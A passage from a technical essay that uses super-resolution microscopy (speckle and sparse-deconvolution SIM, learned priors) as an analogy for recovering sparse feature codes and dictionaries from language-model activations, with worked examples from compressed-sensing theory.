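The proof assumes an unlimited number of pictures and requires the microscopist to know the blur, the mean and covariance of the light, and the covariance of the noise. These statistics must be the same across the whole field. The light must also contain no frequencies that the lens blocks, because the calculation has to undo the blur at every speckle frequency. The argument doesn't apply directly to activations, where the mixing matrix is also unknown.

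Sparsity is not on this list. Positivity is still needed, but only to choose the right square root. The light doesn't have to reach zero. Adding 3 to every pattern changes the mean of the light but not its covariance, so the proof would still hold, though in practice the extra light would add noise.

### What it costs not to know the light

The formula for known stripes also applies to a large set of known speckle patterns. If ν_PSF is the cutoff of the lens, they improve resolution by a factor of

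1 + ν_spec/ν_PSF

With unknown patterns, the factor that Idier and colleagues prove is

2ν_spec/ν_PSF

for speckle cutoffs between half of ν_PSF and ν_PSF itself. If the speckle reaches 80 per cent of the lens's cutoff, the gains are 1.8 and 1.6. Detail between those two limits is an open question, and Idier and colleagues conjecture that the mean and covariance determine it only partly. Detail beyond 1.8 is out of reach even for more elaborate statistics, unless one makes further assumptions about the sample.

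When the two cutoffs are equal, both formulas give 2, so in principle not knowing the patterns doesn't reduce the resolution. The cutoffs are nearly equal when the same lens delivers the speckle and collects the fluorescence. But a dye absorbs shorter wavelengths than it emits, which puts the speckle's cutoff about 10 per cent above the lens's. Strictly speaking, this violates a condition of the proof. Idier and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible but don't prove it.

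Much finer speckle can cause real trouble, at least for a simpler method that uses only the variance at each pixel. Labouesse, Idier and colleagues (2023), in *Super-resolution capacity of variance-based stochastic fluorescence microscopy*, proved that the variance alone determines the sample up to twice the lens's cutoff when the speckle's covariance has the same shape as the blur. They also found a counterexample for finer speckle. A sample with very fine stripes of strength B around an average density A can produce the same variance everywhere as a uniform sample of density

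√(A² + wB²)

where w depends on the lens, the speckle and the stripe frequency. With A = 10, B = 5 and w = 0.2, a uniform density of about 10.25 would look identical. Even the average density is then ambiguous from the variance alone. Finer light extends the reach when the pattern is known, but here it makes the answer less certain.

Idier and colleagues tested the covariance method on a simulated star-shaped sample, using a penalty that doesn't favour sparse samples so that any extra resolution would come from the data. With the exact covariance, which would take infinitely many pictures to measure, the reconstruction doubled the resolution, as predicted. With 100 noisy pictures the gain was smaller but obvious, and with 1,000 it was close to that limit. This improvement makes sense, because a variance estimated from 100 independent, normally distributed readings is typically off by about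 14 per cent, and one from 1,000 by about 4.5 per cent.

The test image was only 80 by 80 pixels, but its covariance matrix is 6,400 by 6,400, and the algorithm has to invert a matrix of that size at every step. Idier and colleagues call this computation prohibitive for realistic images.

*Structured illumination microscopy with unknown patterns and a statistical prior* (Yeh, Tian and Waller, 2017) avoids the large matrix by estimating the patterns first. The method averages all the pictures to get a blurred image of the sample, uses it to estimate each light pattern, and calculates how strongly the light and the recorded brightness vary together at each point. A final step uses the covariance of the patterns to sharpen the result. Yeh and colleagues report resolution twice as fine as an ordinary microscope's, compared with up to about 2.4 times for conventional SIM by the same measure. The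 method still has four settings to tune, but each can be adjusted separately, and they consider it less sensitive to tuning than the earlier blind algorithms.

Unknown light also requires more pictures. *Sample Motion for Structured Illumination Fluorescence Microscopy* (2025) describes a microscope that measures one fixed speckle pattern in advance and then moves the sample across it. Because the light is known, about ten pictures are enough, compared with about 50 in earlier speckle experiments. The extra pictures expose the sample to more light. Idier and colleagues accept that random patterns may not be the best choice when an operator can control the light accurately inside the sample.

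## Sparsity used to go past the microscope's cutoff

Structured light extends a microscope's cutoff to k₀ + k₁, and the images contain no finer detail. To show finer detail, an algorithm has to fill in the missing frequencies using an assumption about the sample, called a prior. A common prior is that the sample is mostly dark. Blind-SIM needs a weaker assumption, because the dark areas can come from the illumination instead.

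### Nearly black samples

The maximum entropy method sometimes produces images ten times finer than standard linear methods can. Donoho and colleagues noticed that its dramatic successes all seemed to involve "nearly black" objects, which have zero brightness almost everywhere. They showed that such gains in resolution are possible only if the object is nearly black.

*Super-Resolution of Positive Sources* (Morgenshtern and Candès, 2015) explains that the condition mentioned for blind-SIM, that fewer points are lit than half the number of measurements, is enough to recover any non-negative one-dimensional image when the measurements have no noise. For example, suppose a lens passes 11 spatial frequencies from a line of 92 positions. Each frequency supplies two numbers, a strength and a position, and the average brightness supplies one more, so the number of measurements, n, is 23. The image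 can then be recovered if at most 11 of the 92 positions are lit.

This is enough because the 11 visible frequencies can form a pattern that is zero at every lit position, for up to 11 positions, and positive everywhere else. Multiplying the sample by this pattern and adding up the result gives a total that involves only frequencies the lens passes, so the picture determines it. For the true sample, that total is zero. Any other non-negative sample that fits the picture must also give zero, so it can have light only at the same positions. The picture then supplies enough equations to find the brightness at each one. If the sample could be negative, positive and negative contributions might cancel and the argument would fail. For a network with a known dictionary and non-negative codes, the equivalent would be a weighting of the activation's entries that gives zero for each active feature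 and a positive number for every other feature.

Without noise, lit points can be recovered however close together they are, but points that may have negative values need to be farther apart. Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, proved that a simple optimisation recovers such points exactly if they are at least two periods of the finest visible stripe apart. An ordinary microscope would already show points at that spacing as separate, so the gain is in locating them precisely.

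With noise, crowding matters even for positive points. Morgenshtern and Candès bound the error by the noise multiplied by a constant and by

(N/n)^{2r}

where N is the number of positions and r describes how many lit points may cluster together. If N/n is 4, this factor is 16 for r = 1, 256 for r = 2 and 4,096 for r = 3. No other method can do much better, because the exponent can't fall below 2r − 1. They consider it nearly impossible in practice to separate more than three points within half a period of the finest visible stripe. A large sample can still contain many points, as long as they are spread out.

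### Sparse deconvolution, step by step

Cells are full of filaments and membranes, which are rarely isolated points. *Sparse deconvolution improves the resolution of live-cell super-resolution fluorescence microscopy* (2021), by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, nevertheless reports a resolution of about 60 nanometres in live cells, at up to 564 frames a second. The method, Sparse-SIM, starts from a finished SIM image f and first looks for an image g that minimises

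(λ/2)‖f − b − g‖² + R(g) + λ_L1‖g‖₁

The first term, the data term, keeps g close to the SIM image minus a smooth background b. The background step is optional and estimates b from the coarsest components of the image.

R(g), the continuity term, adds up the absolute second differences between neighbouring pixels and between successive frames. For example, three pixels with brightness 0, 10 and 0 have a second difference of −20, whereas 4, 5 and 6 have one of zero. The microscope's blur should spread every point over at least three pixels in each direction, so a lone bright pixel is probably noise. The term suppresses noise but also blurs the image.

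The sparsity term counteracts that blurring. If we leave out the continuity term for simplicity, the best g at each pixel is f − b − λ_L1/λ, or zero if that is negative. Suppose two bright lines have a brightness of 10 and the gap between them has a brightness of 8. Subtracting 6 leaves the lines at 4 and the gap at 2, so the gap goes from 20 per cent darker than the lines to 50 per cent darker. A dip caused by noise would deepen in the same way. Too large a penalty turns the whole image black, as one of the method's developers acknowledges in the essay *Physical resolution might be meaningless if in the mathematical space*.

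Zhao and colleagues justify this term by saying that sharper images have a smaller sum of absolute brightness, but that can't be true in general. Morgenshtern and Candès point out that a microscope's blur conserves the total light, so a non-negative sample and its blurred image have the same sum. The sharper image does have the smaller sum if, for example, both are scaled to the same peak brightness. The penalty by itself therefore favours dimmer images rather than sharper ones.

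The final step is deconvolution, which looks for the image x that would give g when blurred by the microscope:

minimise ‖g − Ax‖²

where A is the blur. For noisy images, Zhao and colleagues use the Richardson–Lucy algorithm. It blurs its current estimate, divides the target image by the result, and multiplies the estimate by a blurred version of that ratio. If the target is 12 where the blurred estimate is 10, the estimate rises by roughly a fifth. The computer repeats this many times.

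Richardson–Lucy creates new frequencies by multiplication, as SIM does. In SIM one of the factors is the sample itself, but Richardson–Lucy multiplies two images in the computer, so any frequency it produces above the cutoff is an extrapolation.

That extrapolation can be very accurate without noise. In a simulation with a blur about 90 nanometres wide, Richardson–Lucy separated lines only 10 nanometres apart after 2,000 rounds. With even weak noise, it couldn't separate lines 70 nanometres apart. Sparse deconvolution is meant to remove enough noise for the extrapolation to work. In similar simulations it separated lines 50 to 60 nanometres apart, although some lines came out twisted under heavy noise.

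### How much the 60 nanometres proves

The best evidence comes from a manufactured slide with pairs of fluorescent lines at known distances. At normal brightness, standard SIM could separate lines 150 nanometres apart, SIM followed by Richardson–Lucy deconvolution could separate lines 120 nanometres apart, and Sparse-SIM could separate lines 60 nanometres apart. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the signal-to-noise ratio to an eighth of its original value, the smallest distance Sparse-SIM could separate rose to 90 nanometres. At a sixteenth, it rose to about 120 nanometres, roughly the optical limit, though the contrast was still better than with the other methods.

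They also imaged nuclear pores, DNA folded into known shapes, and caveolae, which are small pits in the cell membrane that only nonlinear SIM had previously shown as rings in live cells. These tests show that the method can recover real detail beyond the cutoff. But a sparsity assumption suits a pair of lines on a dark background much better than a crowded cell.

In the essay *Sparse deconvolution*, the project's leader recalls that reviewers asked whether the resolution had really increased or the software had just oversharpened the image and clipped its background. They also asked how users should choose the software's thirteen settings, three of which need careful tuning for each kind of image. The leader was most troubled by the objection that users must know what a sample should look like to pick good settings, and if they already know that, they may not need the method.

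The team answered with more tests, a step-by-step tuning guide and a list of limitations. The leader also argued that microscopists have always judged deconvolution partly by eye. As a rule of thumb, users with pixels of about 32 nanometres should treat any structure narrower than two pixels, or 64 nanometres, as a probable artefact and reduce the sparsity setting. The team chose 60 nanometres as the usual limit to avoid overinterpreting images. This limit is sensible, but the finest features in a cell image are then about 60 nanometres wide partly because users tune the software to that width. Their width is therefore weak evidence of the resolution, and the slide with known distances provides much stronger evidence.

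*Answers to fundamental questions in superresolution microscopy* (Heintzmann, 2021) gives another reason to distrust widths. Stripes at the resolution limit can have bright bars only half a period wide, so a narrow line doesn't show that an image contains frequencies above the cutoff. Heintzmann puts methods based on prior knowledge in a separate class from nonlinear optical ones, and notes that the gain from assuming positive brightness depends on the sample, unlike the gain from ordinary SIM.

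Different settings also give different images. Zhao and colleagues simulated complete and broken rings 80 nanometres across and processed the same noisy image with two sets of parameters. Both results showed the broken rings, but they differed from each other and neither exactly matched the correct image. The team's leader acknowledged in an essay that the team had no clear picture of how the method works and did not fully understand its limits.

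Some users then reported that Sparse-SIM "induces" regular patterns in images. In *A quantitative peek into the superresolution subcellular world*, the developers traced the patterns to strong or uneven background light. By their account, SIM reconstruction had moved some of this coarse signal to high frequencies, leaving a faint periodic texture. Regular stripes are both continuous and sparse, so neither prior removed them, and sparse deconvolution made them stronger. The texture could therefore look acceptable before processing and mislead a user afterwards.

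*Quantitative structured illumination microscopy via a physical model-based background filtering algorithm* models light from outside the focal plane and removes it before reconstruction. In other SIM software, this method also reduced honeycomb artefacts in mitochondria and raised contrast by about 30 per cent. When it replaced the earlier background method in Sparse-SIM, brightness along actin filaments varied only a quarter to half as much, and measured filament density and average length rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Both versions had a nominal resolution below 70 nanometres, yet they gave quite different filament lengths. The more continuous filaments are probably closer to the truth.

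### Why crowding uses up the gain

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical foundation of sparsity-based multi-illumination super-resolution*, give a formula for how close together n points can be if a single picture is to locate them reliably:

(C/Ω) × (σ/m)^{1/(2n−1)}

Here Ω is the cutoff, σ the noise level, m the strength of the weakest point, and C a constant that may depend on n. Below roughly this distance, there are arrangements of points that no method can locate stably.

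If the noise is 1 per cent of the weakest point's strength, the factor that multiplies C/Ω is 0.01^{1/3}, or about 0.22, for two points. For ten points it is 0.01^{1/19}, or about 0.78, so most of the benefit is lost. To reduce the distance for ten points to half of C/Ω, the noise would have to be 0.5¹⁹ of the weakest point's strength, or about one part in 524,000.

Taking several pictures with different light patterns improves the exponent to 1/n:

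| Nearby points | Factor for one picture | Factor for several ideal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

"Ideal" patterns distinguish the points as clearly as possible. Two patterns that each light only one of two points do this perfectly, while patterns that always brighten and dim both points together don't distinguish them at all. In an intermediate case, one pattern has brightness 1 at the first point and 0.5 at the second, and the other pattern has the reverse. By Liu and colleagues' measure, incoherence, this doubles the effective noise ratio from 0.01 to 0.02. Closely spaced phases amplified noise in standard SIM for the same reason.

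The factors in the table don't give distances directly, because the two formulas have different constants. For several patterns, the guaranteed distance is about six times the table's factor, in units of the Rayleigh limit π/Ω, which is half a period of the finest visible stripe. The guaranteed distance is therefore about 0.6 times the Rayleigh limit for two points, but 2.4 times the limit for five. A real microscope may do better, since this is only a sufficient condition.

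Liu and colleagues based their theory on BEAM, a microscope that estimates a few changing speckle patterns and then looks for a sparse, non-negative sample that fits all the pictures. It improved resolution about threefold. Stochastic optical reconstruction microscopy (STORM) instead makes the sample sparse in time. Dye molecules switch on and off at random, and only a few, far apart, are lit in each picture, so the computer can locate each one precisely. STORM reaches a resolution of tens of nanometres but needs tens of thousands of pictures, which makes it too slow for many live cells.

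Light patterns can't be ideal for points that are very close together, because diffraction limits how quickly brightness can change from one place to the next. Taking this into account, Liu and Ammari (2023) show in *An Operator Theory for Analyzing the Resolution of Multi-illumination Imaging Modalities* that the resolution depends mainly on the sum of the lens's cutoff and the highest frequency in the light, the same k₀ + k₁ as in ordinary SIM. Sparsity can improve the resolution further, "but only for resolving very sparse sources".

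These limits don't carry over directly to activations. They arise because two neighbouring points produce almost identical blurs, so neighbouring columns of H are nearly parallel. A dictionary with nearly perpendicular columns wouldn't have that problem, although the columns for closely related features might still be nearly parallel.

### A learned prior

SIMFormer replaces the sparsity rule with a prior learned from images. In *Self-supervised prior learning improves structured illumination microscopy resolution*, Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) report an effective resolution of about 45 nanometres from the usual nine SIM pictures. This is about a fivefold gain over the 229 nanometres they give as the lens's limit. The λ/(2NA) formula gives a limit of about 188 nanometres, which would make the gain about fourfold.

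The network receives raw pictures with up to about 75 per cent of their patches hidden, and has to predict the sample, the light patterns, the background and the blur from the rest. A forward model combines these predictions into simulated pictures, which are compared with the real ones. Training therefore doesn't require knowing the true sample, as with the fast version of blind-SIM. To fill in the hidden patches, the network has to learn regularities such as the continuity of filaments and the tubular shape of some membranes. Wang and colleagues then train a second version, SIMFormer+, on noisier pictures, using the first version's output as the correct answer. This makes SIMFormer+ more robust to noise, but it can also reproduce the first version's mistakes.

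With an ideal doubling of the lens's reach, the recorded pictures contain stripes down to a period of about 94 nanometres. An image with stripes down to 45 nanometres in every direction covers about 4.3 times as many frequencies, so more than three-quarters of them have to come from the prior. The network infers these missing frequencies from the measured ones, but the inference is only as good as the match between the sample and what the network has learned.

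Wang and colleagues argue that SIMFormer avoids hallucinations that conflict with the statistics of its training data. Hallucinations that match those statistics are harder to rule out, because a false tubule can look plausible and still fit the raw images.

The simulations provide some evidence that the inferred detail can be right. SIMFormer resolved rings about 75 nanometres across, whereas Sparse-SIM needed at least 125 and blind-SIM 165. Wang and colleagues gave the other two methods information that SIMFormer had to estimate, and tuned those methods' settings extensively. But they trained and tested SIMFormer on separate samples of the same types of structure, so these tests show how well the prior works on familiar shapes.

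For real cells they used BioSR, a public collection of SIM images with no ground truth at this resolution. They estimated resolution by decorrelation analysis, which uses only the image itself. The estimates were 46.5 nanometres for SIMFormer and about 100 for Sparse-SIM, much coarser than the 60 that Zhao and colleagues reported on their own microscope. Blind-SIM scored better than Sparse-SIM, at about 74 nanometres, even though its images had significant artefacts, so the score can't be used to judge whether fine detail is real.

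SIMFormer also showed tubules about 80 nanometres wide in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell. That agrees with earlier STORM studies, so the structures are at least realistic. Imaging the same cell with both methods would be a stronger test, because it could show whether each tubule is in the right place. An easier test would be to train several networks on different kinds of structure and give them the same raw pictures. If their outputs all fitted the pictures but differed in a fine detail, the pictures alone couldn't have determined that detail.

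## Known feature directions: when one activation vector determines its sparse code

A language model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries might represent a million features. Even with a known dictionary, each activation would give only 4,096 equations for a million unknown feature coefficients. Compressed sensing explains when sparsity can make up for the missing equations.

### Three directions in a plane

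A small example shows most of what can happen. The activation vector has two entries, and there are three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three feature directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the activation. The null space consists of exactly these changes.

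It follows that v₁ + v₂ = −v₃. The code (1, 1, 0) therefore produces the same activation as (0, 0, −1), where only the third feature is active and its strength is negative. If negative strengths are possible, we can't tell from the activation which code is correct. If they are impossible and at most two features are active, the code must be (1, 1, 0). This is because every code that produces this activation has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and only t = 0 gives at least one zero and no negative strengths.

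Positivity alone is not enough, because (2, 2, 1) and (6, 6, 5) fit equally well. Sparsity rules those out, but it gives the wrong answer if all three features are active. For example, if the true code is (5, 4, 3), the recovered code is (2, 1, 0), which still fits the activation vector exactly. If all three features are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the activation vector is zero.

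### When a sparse code is unique

Two different codes that produce the same activation differ by a non-zero vector in the dictionary's null space. If every such vector has many non-zero entries, the two codes can't both be sparse. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, express this with the spark of a dictionary, whose columns are the feature directions. The spark is the smallest number of columns that can be combined, with weights that aren't all zero, to add up to zero. A code that fits the activation and has fewer than half as many active features as the spark is always the sparsest one that fits.

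The three directions have a spark of 3, which guarantees a unique answer only for codes with one active feature. This limit can't be raised for signed codes, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activation vector.

Random directions have the largest possible spark, one more than the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a code with up to 2,048 active features would then be the sparsest that fits, even with a million features to choose from. This guarantee is of little practical use because computing the spark of a particular dictionary and finding the sparsest code both require searching through sets of columns, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features from a million. The spark also doesn't account for noise, since columns that almost cancel still count as independent.

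Coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two feature directions, where the overlap of two unit vectors is the absolute value of their inner product. A code is the unique sparsest one if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example every overlap is 0.5, so k must be below 1.5, the same limit as before. For large dictionaries this condition is far stricter than the spark condition, because it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest. A million directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0156 in any arrangement, so the condition can cover at most 32 active features. Random directions would typically have a coherence of about 0.11, which lowers the limit to about five.

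Restricted isometry concerns whole groups of columns. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a one-sided version, which requires a constant γ above zero such that

‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries

The difference between two codes with k active features has at most 2k non-zero entries. If both codes give the same activation, D maps this difference to zero. When γ > 0, the difference must then be zero, so the two codes are identical. In the example, γ is about 0.71 for k = 1. For k = 2 it is zero, because D maps (1, 1, 1) to zero, which has fewer than 2k = 4 non-zero entries.

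The two-sided version also limits how much D can lengthen a sparse vector. If D changes the squared length of every vector with 2k non-zero entries by less than a fraction √2 − 1 (about 41 per cent), an efficient algorithm can recover the code. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions fail it even for k = 1, because they change the squared length by up to 50 per cent, but codes with one active feature are still recoverable.

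### Why the smallest absolute sum finds the sparse code

Among the codes that fit the activation vector, the efficient algorithm looks for the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem, but not the problem of minimising the number of active features. An SAE's sparsity penalty uses the same sum.

Suppose the true code is (1, 0, 0). The codes that fit are (1 + t, t, t), and their absolute sum is |1 + t| + 2|t|. Making t slightly negative reduces the active feature's term by |t| but adds 2|t| from the two inactive ones, so the sum is smallest at t = 0. Minimising the sum of squares would instead give (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), with every feature active, because small strengths add very little to the sum when squared.

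With (1, 1, 0), a negative t brings two strengths closer to zero and moves only one away from it. The algorithm therefore chooses (0, 0, −1) if negative strengths are allowed, and finds the true code if they aren't.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If less than half of the total change falls on the active features, moving along the null space increases the absolute sum. In a dictionary with coherence μ, no single feature can account for more than μ/(1 + μ) of the total change, because the other columns must cancel its contribution and each overlaps with it by at most μ. The k active features therefore account for less than half whenever k < ½(1 + 1/μ), which is the uniqueness condition. In the example, each feature accounts for exactly a third.

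In practice, the method works well beyond this limit. Bruckstein and colleagues generated random sparse codes for a dictionary of 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The dictionary's coherence of 0.424 guaranteed recovery for only one active feature, while its spark guaranteed that codes with up to 50 active features were the sparsest possible. Minimising the sum of absolute strengths and orthogonal matching pursuit both recovered codes with up to 26 active features. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly picks the direction that best matches what is left of the activation, refits the strengths of all the directions picked so far, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

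### How much positivity helps

In the three-direction example, we needed sparsity as well as positivity. Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein (2008), in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*, give a condition under which a sufficiently sparse non-negative code is the only non-negative code that fits, sparse or not. The condition is that some weighting of the activation's entries gives a positive number for every feature direction, which means that all the directions lie on the same side of a plane through the origin.

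Such a weighting fixes a weighted total of the strengths, so no strength can rise unless another falls. A microscope has one because its blur conserves the total light. Most dictionaries whose entries are all 0 or 1 also have one. For these, *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that the number of active features can be a fixed fraction of the number of dimensions. The three directions have no such weighting because they add up to zero, so their weighted values also add up to zero and can't all be positive. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost certainly lack one too, for a similar reason.

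Even without such a weighting, positivity can help the absolute-sum method. In *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*, Donoho and Tanner (2006) calculated where the method starts to fail for random directions in very large problems. With half as many dimensions as features, it recovers most signed codes if the number of active features is below 38 per cent of the number of dimensions. For non-negative codes, the limit rises to 56 per cent. The two limits converge as the number of features grows relative to the number of dimensions, so knowing that strengths are non-negative helps little with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, at least if the directions are random.

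### Reading features by projection

The basic SAE encoder projects the activation onto each feature direction by taking their inner product, then applies the offset and ReLU.

In the example, the activation for (1, 1, 0) is v₁ + v₂. Projecting it onto v₁ gives 0.5 instead of 1, because the second feature contributes −0.5. Projecting it onto v₂ also gives 0.5, and projecting it onto v₃ gives −1, which the encoder sets to zero. The encoder finds the right features but halves their strengths. If the true strengths are 3 and 1, the projections onto v₁ and v₂ are 2.5 and −0.5, so the encoder misses the second feature.

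Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the network's forward model, y = Dz. Linear accessibility means that we can also read each strength, to within some error ε, by taking the inner product of the activation with a fixed probe vector. For m features with k active, nonlinear methods such as minimising the absolute sum need a number of dimensions on the order of

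k log(m/k)

while linear reading needs at least on the order of

k² log(m/k) / log k

About k² log m dimensions are enough for linear reading, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

The interference error in one reading is a sum of up to k overlaps, so to keep it below ε for every possible combination, each overlap has to be below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow as k².

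Better probes don't avoid this, even though a probe doesn't have to point in the same direction as its feature. Garg and colleagues show this using a matrix of every probe's response to every feature, which would ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All the information passes through d dimensions, so the matrix has rank at most d, which limits how close it can be to the ideal. If d is too small, some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates only those k features changes the probe's reading by more than ε. Adding an offset and a ReLU doesn't change the order of growth of the required d, so the basic SAE encoder has the same limitation.

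That argument requires accurate readings for every combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, instead considers one fixed set of active features and random directions. Positive and negative overlaps then partly cancel, so the total interference grows only as √k, and about k log m dimensions are enough for accurate readings.

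### A million features with 100 active

These formulas describe how the number of dimensions grows, but the actual number also depends on constants that some of the theorems leave out. The table uses natural logarithms, and its bottom two rows allow an error of 0.5 on strengths of at most 1.

| Method and codes covered | Formula and constant | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, order of growth (Garg and colleagues) | k ln(m/k), constant assumed to be 1 | 921 |
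| Absolute sum, most codes (Donoho and Tanner) | 2k ln(m/d) | 1,325 |
| Absolute sum, all codes (Donoho and Tanner) | 2e·k ln(m/(d√π)) | 2,900 |
| Linear, order of growth (Garg and colleagues) | k² ln(m/k)/ln k, constant assumed to be 1 | 20,000 |
| Projection, fixed set of features, 1 per cent failure (Vompa) | 8k ln(200m) | 15,300 |
| Projection, all codes (Garg and colleagues) | 16k² ln m | 2.2 million |

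A width of 4,096 is enough for the absolute-sum method, even if it has to work for every code. By Donoho and Tanner's formulas, the method could recover every code with up to about 150 active features at that width, and most codes with up to about 370. The formulas are approximations for very large problems with random directions and no noise.

For projection, 4,096 dimensions is below all three figures, but none of them is a proven minimum. The 20,000 depends on the assumed constant, and the lower bound behind it applies only if the allowed error ε is above k^{1.5}√5/√m. Here that is 2.24, more than twice the largest possible strength. With a million features and an error of 0.5, the theorem covers at most 36 active features. Garg and colleagues also state a version for features that are either on or off, under the milder condition k < √m, but their proof relies on the same matrix result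 and seems to need something closer to the stricter condition. The construction behind the 2.2 million is wasteful at this size, since a million dimensions would give every feature its own.

With 100 random directions active at strength 1, the interference on any other feature has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. If we count a feature as active when its projection exceeds 0.5, we find nearly all of the 100 active features but also about 690 false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes practically all the false ones but misses about ten of the active ones. One-pass projection at this width is therefore usable but inaccurate. A nonlinear method could in principle recover the same codes exactly.

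### Noise and directions that are not well spread

All these guarantees need well-spread feature directions, and most of the figures above assume random ones. Training doesn't necessarily produce such directions. Peng and colleagues make restricted isometry part of their definition of a dictionary, so applying their results to a real network means assuming that its directions have this property. Vompa acknowledges that nothing guarantees the uniform directions the theorem assumes, and cites work by Prieto and colleagues in which features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This similarity may even help the network, because each feature then strengthens the readout of the other.

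Suppose two such directions overlap by 0.95. The coherence of the whole dictionary is then at least 0.95, so its guarantee covers only one active feature, even if the other 999,998 directions overlap very little. The same pair also weakens the restricted isometry guarantee by limiting γ to at most 0.22. The other features may still be easy to recover, but we can no longer prove it with these theorems.

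Linear reading can separate features with similar directions if the probes are chosen well. As Garg and colleagues point out, the probe for "Christmas" has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction for "December", but the two directions themselves don't have to be perpendicular. They construct dictionaries in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear reading still works. However, the probes have to be longer. With an overlap of 0.95, a probe that ignores "December" and reads "Christmas" at full strength has length 3.2 and amplifies noise by that factor. In the three-direction example, no probe can isolate one feature, because any probe's responses to the three directions add up to zero.

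For well-spread directions, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, proved that the error in the code is at most proportional to the noise. If the noise has length δ, and we choose the sparsest code that fits to within δ, the error is at most

2δ / √(1 − μ(2k − 1))

With a million directions spread as far apart as possible in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is 2.4δ for ten active features and 15δ for 32. The corresponding guarantee for the absolute-sum method covers at most 16 active features. Donoho and colleagues found that typical errors in their simulations were much smaller than the bounds.

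The noise in a network may be too large for such bounds to be useful. When Vompa trained SAEs with 32 active features on an image model, the one-pass encoder left 30 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and an encoder based on matching pursuit left 24 per cent. A larger dictionary would probably explain some of the remaining variance. But an error of 24 per cent of the variance is about half as long as the typical activation, measured from the mean, and doubling that error gives a bound about as large as the code itself.

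The list of active features can be wrong even when the errors in their estimated strengths are small. Donoho and colleagues observe that scientists routinely fit sparse models to noisy data and trust the terms that appear. They prove that this trust can be justified under suitable conditions if the algorithm's assumed noise level is set considerably higher than the actual noise. Every feature it reports is then real, though it may miss weak ones.

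When features have similar directions, a little noise can change which ones appear in the sparse code. If "Christmas" is active at strength 1 and "December" is absent, noise of length 0.16 is enough to make "December" fit the activation as well as "Christmas" does, compared with 0.71 if the directions were perpendicular. If both are active at strength 1, "Christmas" alone at 1.95 reproduces the activation with an error of 16 per cent, so an algorithm that tolerates that much error and prefers fewer features will drop one of them. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of an unusual combination that a model may need to represent. In such a text, the usual association between "Christmas" and "December" would be misleading, and a false "December" would be hard to detect from the activation alone.

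## Unknown feature directions: when the dictionary can be learned from many activations

Researchers don't know a trained network's feature directions in advance, so they have to estimate both the dictionary D and the codes from the activations, a problem called dictionary learning. The usual procedure holds D fixed and looks for a sparse code that fits each activation, then holds the codes fixed and adjusts D to reduce the reconstruction error, and repeats these two steps.

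Some ambiguity always remains, because reordering the features doesn't change the activations, and neither does doubling the length of a column while halving that feature's strength in every code. Researchers treat both as harmless and usually give every column a length of 1.

Sparsity makes it possible to have at least as many equations as unknowns. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the directions account for about 4.1 billion unknowns. If we knew which 100 features were active on each input, each input would supply 4,096 equations and add only 100 unknown strengths, so about a million inputs would be enough. In practice we don't know which features are active, and having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

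### Features that always occur together

Suppose feature 1 has direction (1, 0, 0), feature 2 has direction (0, 1, 0), and the two are always active together. Every activation that contains them lies in the plane they span, and any two non-parallel directions in that plane can reproduce it. The activation (3, 5, 0), for example, is also 4 × (1, 1, 0) − 1 × (1, −1, 0). We couldn't work out which pair is correct from more inputs of the same kind.

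Requiring non-negative strengths and penalising their sum narrows the choice, but it can select the wrong pair. If neither strength is ever more than twice the other, all the activations lie between the directions (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Scaled to length 1, these two blends reproduce every activation with non-negative strengths and a smaller penalty than the true features do. For the activation (3, 5, 0), the strengths add up to about 6 instead of 8.

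A third feature can make it possible to determine the feature directions. If some inputs activate features 1 and 3, their activations lie in a different plane, which meets the plane of features 1 and 2 only along the direction of feature 1. Inputs that activate features 2 and 3 determine the other two directions in the same way.

### What the classical theorems require

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, extend this argument to any number of active features. They assume that there is no noise, that no two codes with at most k active features give the same activation, and that every possible set of k features occurs in at least k + 1 inputs, with random strengths. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data using at most k active features per input must then be the true one, apart from the order and scale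 of its features.

For 1,024 features with three active, there are about 178 million possible sets of active features, and the theorem's sufficient number of inputs is about 714 million. For a million features with 100 active, that number is about 10⁴⁴⁴. Far fewer may be enough, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments often succeed with less data.

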